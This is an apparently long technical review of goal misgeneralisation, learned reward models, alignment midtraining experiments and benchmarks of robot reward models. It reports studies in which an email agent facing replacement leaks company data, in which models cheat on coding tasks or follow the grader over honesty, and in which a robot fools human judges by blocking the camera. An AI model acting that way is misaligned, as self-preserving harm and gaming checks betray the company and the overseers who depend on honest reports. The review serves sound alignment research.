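p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

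The upper line averages over agents that each pursue some reward R, and the lower one averages over devices d, which are fixed policies with no goal. In both, η is the prior probability of each candidate. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability above 0.999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The sums are too large to compute in a game like CoinRun, so the researchers judged those policies by watching what they did.

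A success rate can easily hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59 per cent of the changed levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### How much variety breaks the tie

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. That was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

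A little variety in the training data may not be enough to teach agents the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though it no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

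In another maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice was a mistake. But if the designer had meant shape, the agent would collect the wrong objects, and the designer could not tell this from the training score.

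When the training data fit several goals, an agent often learns the one that is easier to learn. In one game, an agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys was probably easier to learn because the agent needed a key for every reward and got the key before the reward.

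Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it reached it. A designer who inspected the critic would therefore have mispredicted what the agent would do.

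### Reward models that rely on the wrong feature

CoinRun's designers could write down the reward. For a fuzzy task, the reward has to be learned, and the data used to learn it can also fit several goals. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward and, as a check, another on the true reward.

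| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward | Behaviour under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | Folds its arm and spins |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | Moves the spoon towards and past the head |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | Flails near the itch |

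Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that a learned reward predicts people's choices well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. In the feeding robot example, let d be the spoon's position minus the mouth's along one axis. The person wants |d| to be small. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where d is positive, so rewarding a low d and rewarding a low |d| ranked the attempts almost identically. The reward model learned to reward a low d, so it scored a spoon behind the head, where d is negative, above one in the mouth.

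The reinforcement learning itself worked, since the agent found behavior that the reward model scored highly. In the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning arm and only 3.4 for the competent policy. Fast spinning was rare in the comparisons, and the few fast movements there happened to coincide with slightly better attempts.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It did not fix the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant input. Leaving information out of the reward model did even more harm. In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent when the reward model no longer received information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy with the same restricted inputs but the true reward succeeded 99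 per cent of the time, so the reward model needed more information than the policy did.

Human-like errors in the comparisons also harm learning, although in theory they are informative when data are unlimited. Tien and colleagues simulated judges who erred at exactly the rates given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting reward models predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as models trained with a faultless judge, but they produced far worse policies. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model has learned the intended goal.

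The scratching robot failed even with more data, a larger reward model and no irrelevant inputs. It improved sharply when the researchers added one input recording whether a proper scratch had just happened. The difficulty was in forming the concept of a proper scratch, which the researchers had now supplied by hand.

### Asking a language model what the person wanted

A pretrained model might supply such concepts instead. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, consider a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The learned reward may cover only paintbrushes, whereas the person would also want modelling clay packed. The method has four steps:

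1. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward R to the demonstrations, in the usual way.
2. GPT-4o receives the demonstrations together with ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, all written out as distances between named objects. It states the intent that would explain the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
3. In a new scene, GPT-4o uses that intent to match each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor.
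4. The old reward scores each new movement as if it involved the matched objects.

If f is the matching, the score of a new movement ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)). The reward R never changes, and the person gives no new demonstrations.

The researchers tested GIFT on a simulated robot arm with more than 50 objects and four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a bag and filling a drawer. The last two tasks each had two possible intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. They compared GIFT with matching objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, and by asking GPT-4o to match them without first naming an intent. They scored each method by how often the resulting reward correctly picked which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 per cent on packing the bag and filling the drawer, and by 7 per cent on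 the two simpler tasks.

Objects that resembled relevant ones only in name or appearance misled the other methods. A toothbrush has a name like a paintbrush's and a broomstick looks like one, but neither belongs in an art bag. Some sets of objects fit two intents. For example, a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver could be sorted by material or by use. Without a stated intent, GPT-4o often dismissed relevant objects as distractors, so its general knowledge was not enough until the demonstrations had narrowed down the purpose. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations recorded on that arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and putting an iPhone in the drawer with the valuables.

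GIFT leaves the ambiguity largely in place and relies on a model that guesses intent well. The researchers' prompt also biases those guesses toward categories, by telling GPT-4o to name categories of objects and avoid naming the objects themselves. This suits the tests, where the true intent is always a category, but someone who wanted only the paintbrush packed would get clay as well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model varies unpredictably in how abstract an intent it names, and that the method can't yet abstain or ask for clarification when the intent is uncertain.

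They also derive a limit on the error that matching introduces:

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L Σ_t (1 − K_t)

K_t is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the new situation at step t and its match, and L is how fast the reward can change as similarity falls. The limit doesn't cover the distance from what the person wants, because R(ξ′) is the learned reward applied directly to the new objects. The method is meant to avoid applying the reward this way, since the result can be arbitrary.

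### The same cheese, two different values

GIFT queries a language model about the goal after the demonstrations. A developer can also influence how a model will interpret demonstrations before training it on them, through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and finetuning that often uses documents written for the purpose. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Spec Midtraining* at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Their documents discuss a model spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why.

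Their simplest experiment has the same design as the one with the yellow and red lines. The finetuning data were chats in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things or for American things, or no wider value. The researchers wrote two specs, each explaining these preferences by a different value, and generated a set of documents from each. They trained one copy of the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B on each set, then finetuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

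The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents but no cheese chats showed these values less strongly. So the chats strengthened the values, although they couldn't have determined on their own which value a copy learned.

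With this approach, the designer writes one explanation instead of many varied demonstrations, and a model expands that explanation into a large collection of documents. But the explanation had to anticipate the finetuning data. Both specs mentioned the same cheese preferences that later appeared in that data, whereas real finetuning data contain ambiguities that nobody has listed.

### An agent that learns it may be replaced

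Li and colleagues then tested the method on higher-stakes behaviour. The model works as an email agent at a company, finds out from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by harmful means such as leaking company data. The finetuning data were short conversations without tools. For this experiment, the spec discussed why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

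With both the documents and the conversations, harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Finetuning on conversations with written-out reasoning alone reduced them only to 48 and 14 per cent. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result.

The researchers also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less finetuning data to reach a given low level of harmful actions if it was first trained on the documents. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less without written-out reasoning and 10 times less with it. At 80,000 conversations, Qwen3 with reasoning did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions took almost no harmful actions by then, so the test was too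 easy to show whether the documents still helped. Each data point also comes from a single training run.

This test differs from the cheese experiment because the spec addressed the temptation that the test presents. The result therefore mainly shows that written principles can carry over from conversation to action. It doesn't show that the model would resist a temptation the spec left out.

Explaining a rule also changed how models applied it. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with the reasons behind them, and the rules with many detailed subrules, matched in length to the second. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. Adding reasons cut this to 2 per cent, and adding subrules cut it to 12 per cent. In Qwen3, the rate fell from 6 per cent to zero with reasons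 and to 2 per cent with subrules.

### Stories about other AI systems

Ordinary pretraining data also includes a great deal of text about AI, including fiction about machines that turn on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text affects how a model behaves in the role of an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one version, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1 per cent of the training data. For another, they added the same kinds of document but with an AI that acts badly, and for a third they removed most text about AI.

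The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. On the questions used to generate the documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Good examples reduced this to 9 per cent, bad examples raised it to 51 per cent, and removing text about AI reduced it to 31 per cent. On questions with no matching documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 40 per cent of the time and the model with good examples did so 6 per cent of the time, while bad examples made no difference.

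A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time. The rates of 45 and 51 per cent could therefore come at least partly from small models guessing, so the evidence that bad stories make models worse is weak. The effect of good examples is much too large for guessing to explain.

The effect also lasted through further training. After finetuning and training on preferences, including many safety examples, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time when a prompt asked it to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining or later gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average performance on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues note that their models were too small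 for tests with tools or long tasks, and that they didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues did both. They trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice's documents, about 340 million tokens. One copy was trained on documents about AI that behaves well and another on documents about AI that behaves badly, while a third received no documents. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

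On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together and they made far fewer bad choices. That order did not hold across seven chat tests, which covered topics such as deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's own spec. The two copies trained on the documents scored about the same on most of these tests, and at least as well as the copy trained without them. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AI did best. In tests where the model acts as an agent, including coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores were too close to tell apart.

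OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make a model more familiar with the subject of misbehaviour, so that it learns good conduct faster later. Similarly, Tice and colleagues had found that after further training, the model with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. If this explanation is right, the documents taught the models about misbehaviour without determining whether they would behave well or badly.

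### Why the results differ

| | Li and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Explain the model's own spec | Show AI characters making choices | Tice's documents |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | 500 million to 5.5 billion | 340 million |
| Training afterwards | Conversations that follow the spec | General and safety examples, then preferences | Reasoning problems, no safety training |
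| Test | Agent facing replacement | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, chat, agent tasks |
| Effect | Large | Large | Clear on the questions, faint or absent elsewhere |

The smallest collection had one of the largest effects, so the amount of text probably isn't the main reason. The content of the documents may matter more. A spec describes the model itself and gives reasons, while a story about how some AI behaved leaves open whether this model should do the same.

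The training that followed is at least as plausible an explanation. Li and colleagues found that their documents did little without conversations that put the principles into practice, and OpenAI's copies were not trained on such conversations. A model can learn to solve mathematics problems without drawing on a story about an honest machine. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but the documents may have little effect without it.

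The two studies also used different tests, and their results disagree less than the headlines suggest. One of OpenAI's chat tests is a blackmail scenario from the same earlier research as Li's agent test. In that scenario, the copy trained on documents about good AI behaved better than the copy trained on documents about bad AI. In both studies, the documents seem to have an effect when the test resembles them. Nobody has varied the documents, the later training and the test one at a time in a single large model, so these explanations remain open.

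Reinforcement learning alone is not enough to explain OpenAI's result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's name for its spec) improved behaviour in new agent tests, and that the improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning.

### When two per cent of the examples disagree

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how firmly documents set a goal. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another describes dispatchers who minimise cost. The finetuning data were 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. The test uses assignments in which the cheapest crew is not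 the one the dispatcher would choose under the charter.

GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after being trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. A second copy, trained on documents about profit, chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a much larger model. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the other goal. Charter choices fell from 90 to 13 per cent in the first copy, and profit choices fell from 92 to 46 per cent in the second.

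This is roughly the result Bayes' rule would give. The cheapest-crew goal explains all 8,192 assignments, while the charter explains them only if 164 are errors that all happen to save money. If each of those 164 is just twice as likely under the cheapest-crew goal, together they multiply the odds in favour of that goal by more than 10⁴⁹, which no realistic prior could outweigh. The documents acted as a prior, and the designer would be mistaken to expect them to act as a constraint. The same share of randomly placed coins, about 2%, had been enough to improve the CoinRun agents, which had not been trained on any text.

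This is a problem for a designer with imperfect data, because mistakes can easily make up 2 per cent of human demonstrations. They often err in the same direction, as they did among the contractors who stared at their waterfalls. Scattered mistakes should do less harm than consistent ones. But the motive from the documents, whichever it was, still weakened when a tenth of the assignments favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit.

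Reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments also weakened the effect of the charter documents. In a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter choices by 34 per cent after ordinary finetuning, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning. When the model did reason, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

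One reason may be that reinforcement learning introduces a rival goal, "do what the grader rewards", which fits the training data perfectly whatever the designer rewards. In a separate experiment, OpenAI used contrasting documents to tell this goal apart from honesty. Some documents taught the model that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the company's leadership demands honesty, and others taught the reverse. In the test, finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. The honesty of a copy of the model saved late in reinforcement learning depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

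### Setting the goal on purpose

A designer who can name the rival goal can fix the problem with little effort by collecting examples where the two goals require different behavior. For the waterfall task, a few recordings of players who walk past a natural waterfall and build their own would distinguish "make a waterfall" from "find a waterfall". The experiments with coins and crews suggest that a small share of such examples can outweigh the rest of the training data, with or without pretraining.

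Wishes that nobody thought to demonstrate are harder to teach, and documents help only partly. Baines and colleagues finetuned models on clear examples of five of the charter's seven rules, then tested the other two, which appeared only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without working through examples. In another experiment, with an invented programming language, models used the undemonstrated rules less and less as finetuning went on. Most of these results come from one training run each, and the researchers expect that AI companies have better training methods.

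A designer can also train the wanted traits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial conduct in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training did not cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Someone still has to judge which conduct is beneficial in order to reward it.

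Asking the model about its goal is not a reliable check on any of these methods. The charter models that followed the charter 90 per cent and 13 per cent of the time gave much the same answers in conversation. Both could state the rules, and they endorsed them about equally often. Their behaviour differed only when following the charter cost more.

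## Benchmarks of reward models built for one task or for many

On a fuzzy task, no simulator can check an agent's attempts, so a person or a reward model has to judge them. The designer can train a reward model for that task alone, which requires new human judgements for each task, or use a general one that somebody else has trained on many tasks.

### An hour of comparisons or one sentence

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They gave the feedback themselves, comparing 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The clips add up to at most an hour of footage, so the reward model had to score nearly all of the robot's behaviour without human help.

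OpenAI's researchers also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand, so it isn't quite a fuzzy task. Writing the function took two hours, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one learned from human comparisons. Comparisons therefore took less effort than code, even for a task that could be coded. On eight simulated robot tasks with a known score, training on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as training on the score itself. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing.

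People have to make new comparisons for every task, and keep making them while the agent trains. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only about the agent's early behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball going in endless volleys.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the comparisons with a sentence. They trained a simulated humanoid to kneel using the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" and CLIP, the model pretrained on pictures and captions. CLIP has one network for text and another for images, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Pretraining pulls the lists for a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. If t is the list for the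 sentence and v the list for the current view of the robot, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (t · v) / (|t| |v|).

The reward increases as the two lists point more closely in the same direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for movements that raise the reward.

One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each of eight poses and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every attempt at five poses, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg.

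The robot learned to kneel every time it was trained on scores from the largest of four CLIP models, and never with the other three. Yet agreement between the models' scores and human labels of the robot's poses improved smoothly with model size. A likely explanation for the sudden jump in success is that kneeling has to score higher than the other poses the robot can reach. If a crouch scores slightly higher, training will lead to a crouch, even if the scores are good on average.

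The human work also went beyond writing the single sentence. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in only 36 per cent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100. The wording of the goal can matter too. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to train agents in a simulated house and on Android phones. An agent earned a point when CLIP scored its goal as a close enough match to the view, compared with a list of other goals. For teaching an agent to open an app, a description of the app's screenshot worked better than the instruction "Open", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe pictures and seldom contain instructions.

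The designer's contribution fell from 900 comparisons to a sentence and some adjustments, but kneeling is easier to specify than a backflip. This method scores each picture separately, and one picture can show a kneeling pose but not the whole movement of a backflip.

### How Robometer learns from failures

Newer reward models score videos. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained image-and-text model with about 4 billion parameters. They trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, together with videos of people. The resulting model, Robometer, receives an instruction and a video, and estimates at each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one better fulfils the instruction. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

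L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

For a successful demonstration of T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T, so it is 0.5 halfway through. The success target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are wrong if the operator keeps recording after finishing the task, as the waterfall contractors did. The team therefore looked at ten recordings from each source to find where the task really ended.

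A failed attempt has no such natural labels. A robot may carry a cup most of the way and then drop it, and nobody has marked how much progress it had made at each moment. The preference loss makes these recordings usable, because a failed attempt is worse than a successful demonstration of the same task. The team could pair failures with successes without asking anyone for new comparisons.

Two other kinds of video pair provide artificial failures. In the first kind, both videos show competent work but only one matches the instruction, and the model learns to assign zero progress to the mismatched video. For the second kind, the team plays part of a demonstration backwards to imitate progress being undone. The model receives eight frames from every video so that it can't use length to judge quality.

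For the main test, the team collected 976 new recordings at three institutions. The recordings showed five types of robot as well as human hands, and three of these six were missing from the training data. The team used Kendall's tau to measure how well the models ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean 82 per cent of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The best competing model scored 0.50.

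The team also trained versions that lacked some of the ingredients.

| Version | Ordering of attempts (Kendall's tau) | Correlation with elapsed time in successful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and success losses only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With preference pairs, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With failed attempts as well | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Smaller network in place of the pretrained model | 0.01 | 0.51 |

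Comparisons helped even before the reward model was trained on any real failures, and adding failures helped further. Without the pretrained image-and-text model, the reward model could no longer rank attempts, although some of that loss may be due to the replacement's smaller size (about 500 million parameters).

Task-specific data can still improve Robometer a great deal. Its tau was 0.44 on a separate collection of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, covering 16 tasks. Finetuning on data from that collection raised tau to 0.80, or to 0.79 with LoRA. The original Qwen model reached only 0.10 after full finetuning on the same data. As with MandRIL's learned prior, broad training in judging tasks made the new examples more useful.

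These scores come from fixed recordings, but an agent that trains against Robometer will produce behaviour that the recordings do not contain. Robometer also cannot measure force or grip, so it can miss a failing grasp until the object visibly slips.

### One average, many robots

A general reward model may work well on one robot and badly on another. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 image-and-text models, including two of their own, on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model scored each finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had checked the reference scores used for comparison.

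RoboReward 8B, the larger of the team's own models, had the smallest average error, at 0.67 of a point. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, ahead of the larger GPT-5 at 0.81. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data, came eleventh with 0.91.

Every leading model did poorly on some sets of recordings. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set and 1.37 on another, from a two-armed robot in Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 on a simple pick-and-place set to 1.49 on one where the robot moves objects without grasping them. Even RoboReward 8B had an average error of 1.39 on a different two-armed robot. Designers therefore can't tell from an overall ranking whether a model will suit their own robot. They would have to score some attempts by hand and compare their scores with the model's.

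Lee and colleagues also used the models to train a real robot arm on two tasks, then tested each trained policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Twenty trials are too few to show that the person was a better judge than RoboReward, but RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is hard to attribute to chance. Human judging also took little work. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so the person had to give at least 86 yes-or-no verdicts per task. For one or two tasks of this kind, a designer might as well do the judging. A general model becomes attractive when there are dozens of tasks, or when nobody wants to stay with the robot during training.

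### Ranking attempts and noticing setbacks

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods in November 2026 and found that "reward" is used for several quantities. Some models estimate whether the task is done, some how far along it is, some which of two attempts is better, and some how much time remains. Robometer estimates the first three at once.

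The survey's benchmark compares 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when each condition of a task became true and when it stopped being true. The resulting record of the task state, meaning which conditions hold at a given moment, doesn't depend on how long the robot has been working or how active it looks.

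The best evaluators rank whole attempts well. When attempts at the same task differed in how much they completed, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, while a random choice would have been right in less than half. GPT-6.1 Sol had a Kendall's tau of 0.70, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.65. Flora-Rewarder, the best specialised reward model, scored 0.57, and Robometer scored 0.47.

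Four general-purpose models now rank robot attempts better than any specialised model in the benchmark. This reverses the result of RoboReward's test, in which a small specialised model beat GPT-5. The new result is strong evidence for broad pretraining, although a specialised model with 4 billion parameters may still be the practical choice when an agent needs millions of scores.

No evaluator reliably tracks progress from moment to moment during an attempt. The researchers checked at one-second intervals whether scores rose when the task state improved and fell when it worsened. Robometer detected 26 per cent of the setbacks, and the smaller RoboReward model only 4 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24 per cent when it received the whole video in order. When it received two frames at a time, it detected 36 per cent, but about two thirds of the setbacks it reported had not happened.

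Some setbacks also look like progress. The general-purpose models detected dropped objects much more often than misplaced ones, because a neat placement looks like success if you don't check the destination against the instruction. Robometer did better on misplaced objects but still missed at least half. In another video, a robot that was supposed to put books back knocked over the whole shelf after about 20 seconds. Five of the nine plotted evaluators lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

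A common benchmark measure hides this weakness. It correlates a model's scores with elapsed time in successful videos, where progress increases with time. A program that ignores the video and reports the elapsed time gets a perfect 1.0. The smaller RoboReward model got 0.81 despite missing nearly every fall. The same problem appears in the earlier table, where the correlation stayed near 0.94 across versions of Robometer while their ability to order attempts doubled.

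The benchmark also includes camera views that don't show the decisive part of the scene. No evaluator had a way to mark a view as inconclusive, and most models that compared two frames still reported progress when the view showed nothing of the task. For reward models that accept several camera views, adding the other cameras recovered what the first one missed. Human judges can also be misled by a camera view. In OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

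Larger models alone are unlikely to fix all this. Model size determined whether the robot learned to kneel in the CLIP experiment, but here the larger model in each specialised series scored much like the smaller one. Liang, Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the training data, the wording of the question and the camera views. How much these gaps matter depends on the use. Choosing the best of ten finished attempts requires only a good ranking, while rewarding an agent at every step requires a score that falls when something goes wrong.

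### The case for recording bad behaviour

Most robot recordings show an expert succeeding, and laboratories often discard the rest. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models overrate bad work because their training data includes too little of it. They tested three models on RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies, score the attempts and explain which of two they prefer. Agreement is the share of pairs that the model and the person put in the same order, and guessing would average 0.5.

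Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 on pick-and-place tasks, but fell to the low or mid 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. On tasks that require a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was between 0.52 and 0.62, so the weakest model was barely better than chance.

The models tended to reward visible progress and overlook how the robot achieved it. In one of the team's own recordings, the robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores. Models have even less information about wishes that a designer leaves out of the instruction, such as not tearing a napkin while folding it.

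Tian and colleagues then tested whether examples of failure at the same task would help. Of the three models, they used only GVL, which prompts GPT-5 to score video frames, so they could add the examples to the prompt without retraining. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding frames from real failures improved agreement by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where mistakes are easy to see, but not on harder tasks.

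For tool use and pouring, the model also needed an example of how its score should change during a failure. To make one, the team had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the attempts as the person had. They then added the worse attempt's scores to the prompt, which improved agreement by about 10 per cent on both kinds of task.

That gain roughly measures how much task-specific evidence adds to a general judge. It is useful for the effort involved, since each example needs only a recorded failure and one human preference. But even at the top of the range for tool use, a 10 per cent improvement would raise agreement only to about 0.7. Finetuning Robometer on thousands of recordings produced a much larger gain, though on a different measure.

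Tian and colleagues argue that web material rarely shows a robot's mistakes together with a person's verdict on them, in reply to the objection that image-and-text models have already seen plenty of accidents there. The people who disagreed with the models had no force or touch signals either, so a camera's inability to record them doesn't explain the disagreement. If the model reported its uncertainty instead, those reports would be hard to calibrate using successes alone, because a model's rate of false approvals depends on attempts that it should have rejected.

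An easier alternative is to make artificial failures from successful recordings, as Lee and colleagues did by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. When they trained their smaller model without these failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But the failures in their test were also artificial, except for those in the RoboArena recordings. On the RoboArena recordings, where robots had really failed, the error was 0.81 with the artificial failures in training and 0.80 without them. The artificial failures may have taught the model to use the instruction, but they did not measurably improve its accuracy on real failures.

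Real failures take more work to collect because a robot has to act out each one and a person then has to reset the scene. Tian and colleagues therefore ask laboratories and companies to start by keeping the failures that already happen in routine work. A designer can do the same on a small scale by saving the robot's bad attempts at the task, with a note on what was wrong with each.

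## Experiments that optimise an agent against a reward model

A saved set of bad attempts can reveal a reward model's weaknesses, but training an agent against the model changes what the agent does. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues conclude that harder optimisation requires a more accurate reward model, because training tends to lead the agent to cases the model scores wrongly.

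### How a correct ranking can still mislead

Designers usually penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point during training. If r(τ) is the score of a whole attempt τ, π0 is the starting policy and π is the new one, training maximises

average r(τ) − β KL(π ‖ π0).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this is

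π*(τ) ∝ π0(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

We find it by multiplying the starting probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior. Any attempt the starting policy never makes keeps a probability of zero, and a smaller β gives the scores more influence.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. With invented scores and β = 0.3, the calculation looks like this:

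| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.3) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 14.4 | 45% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 12.2 | 31% |
| Anything else | 69% | 0.20 | 1.9 | 24% |

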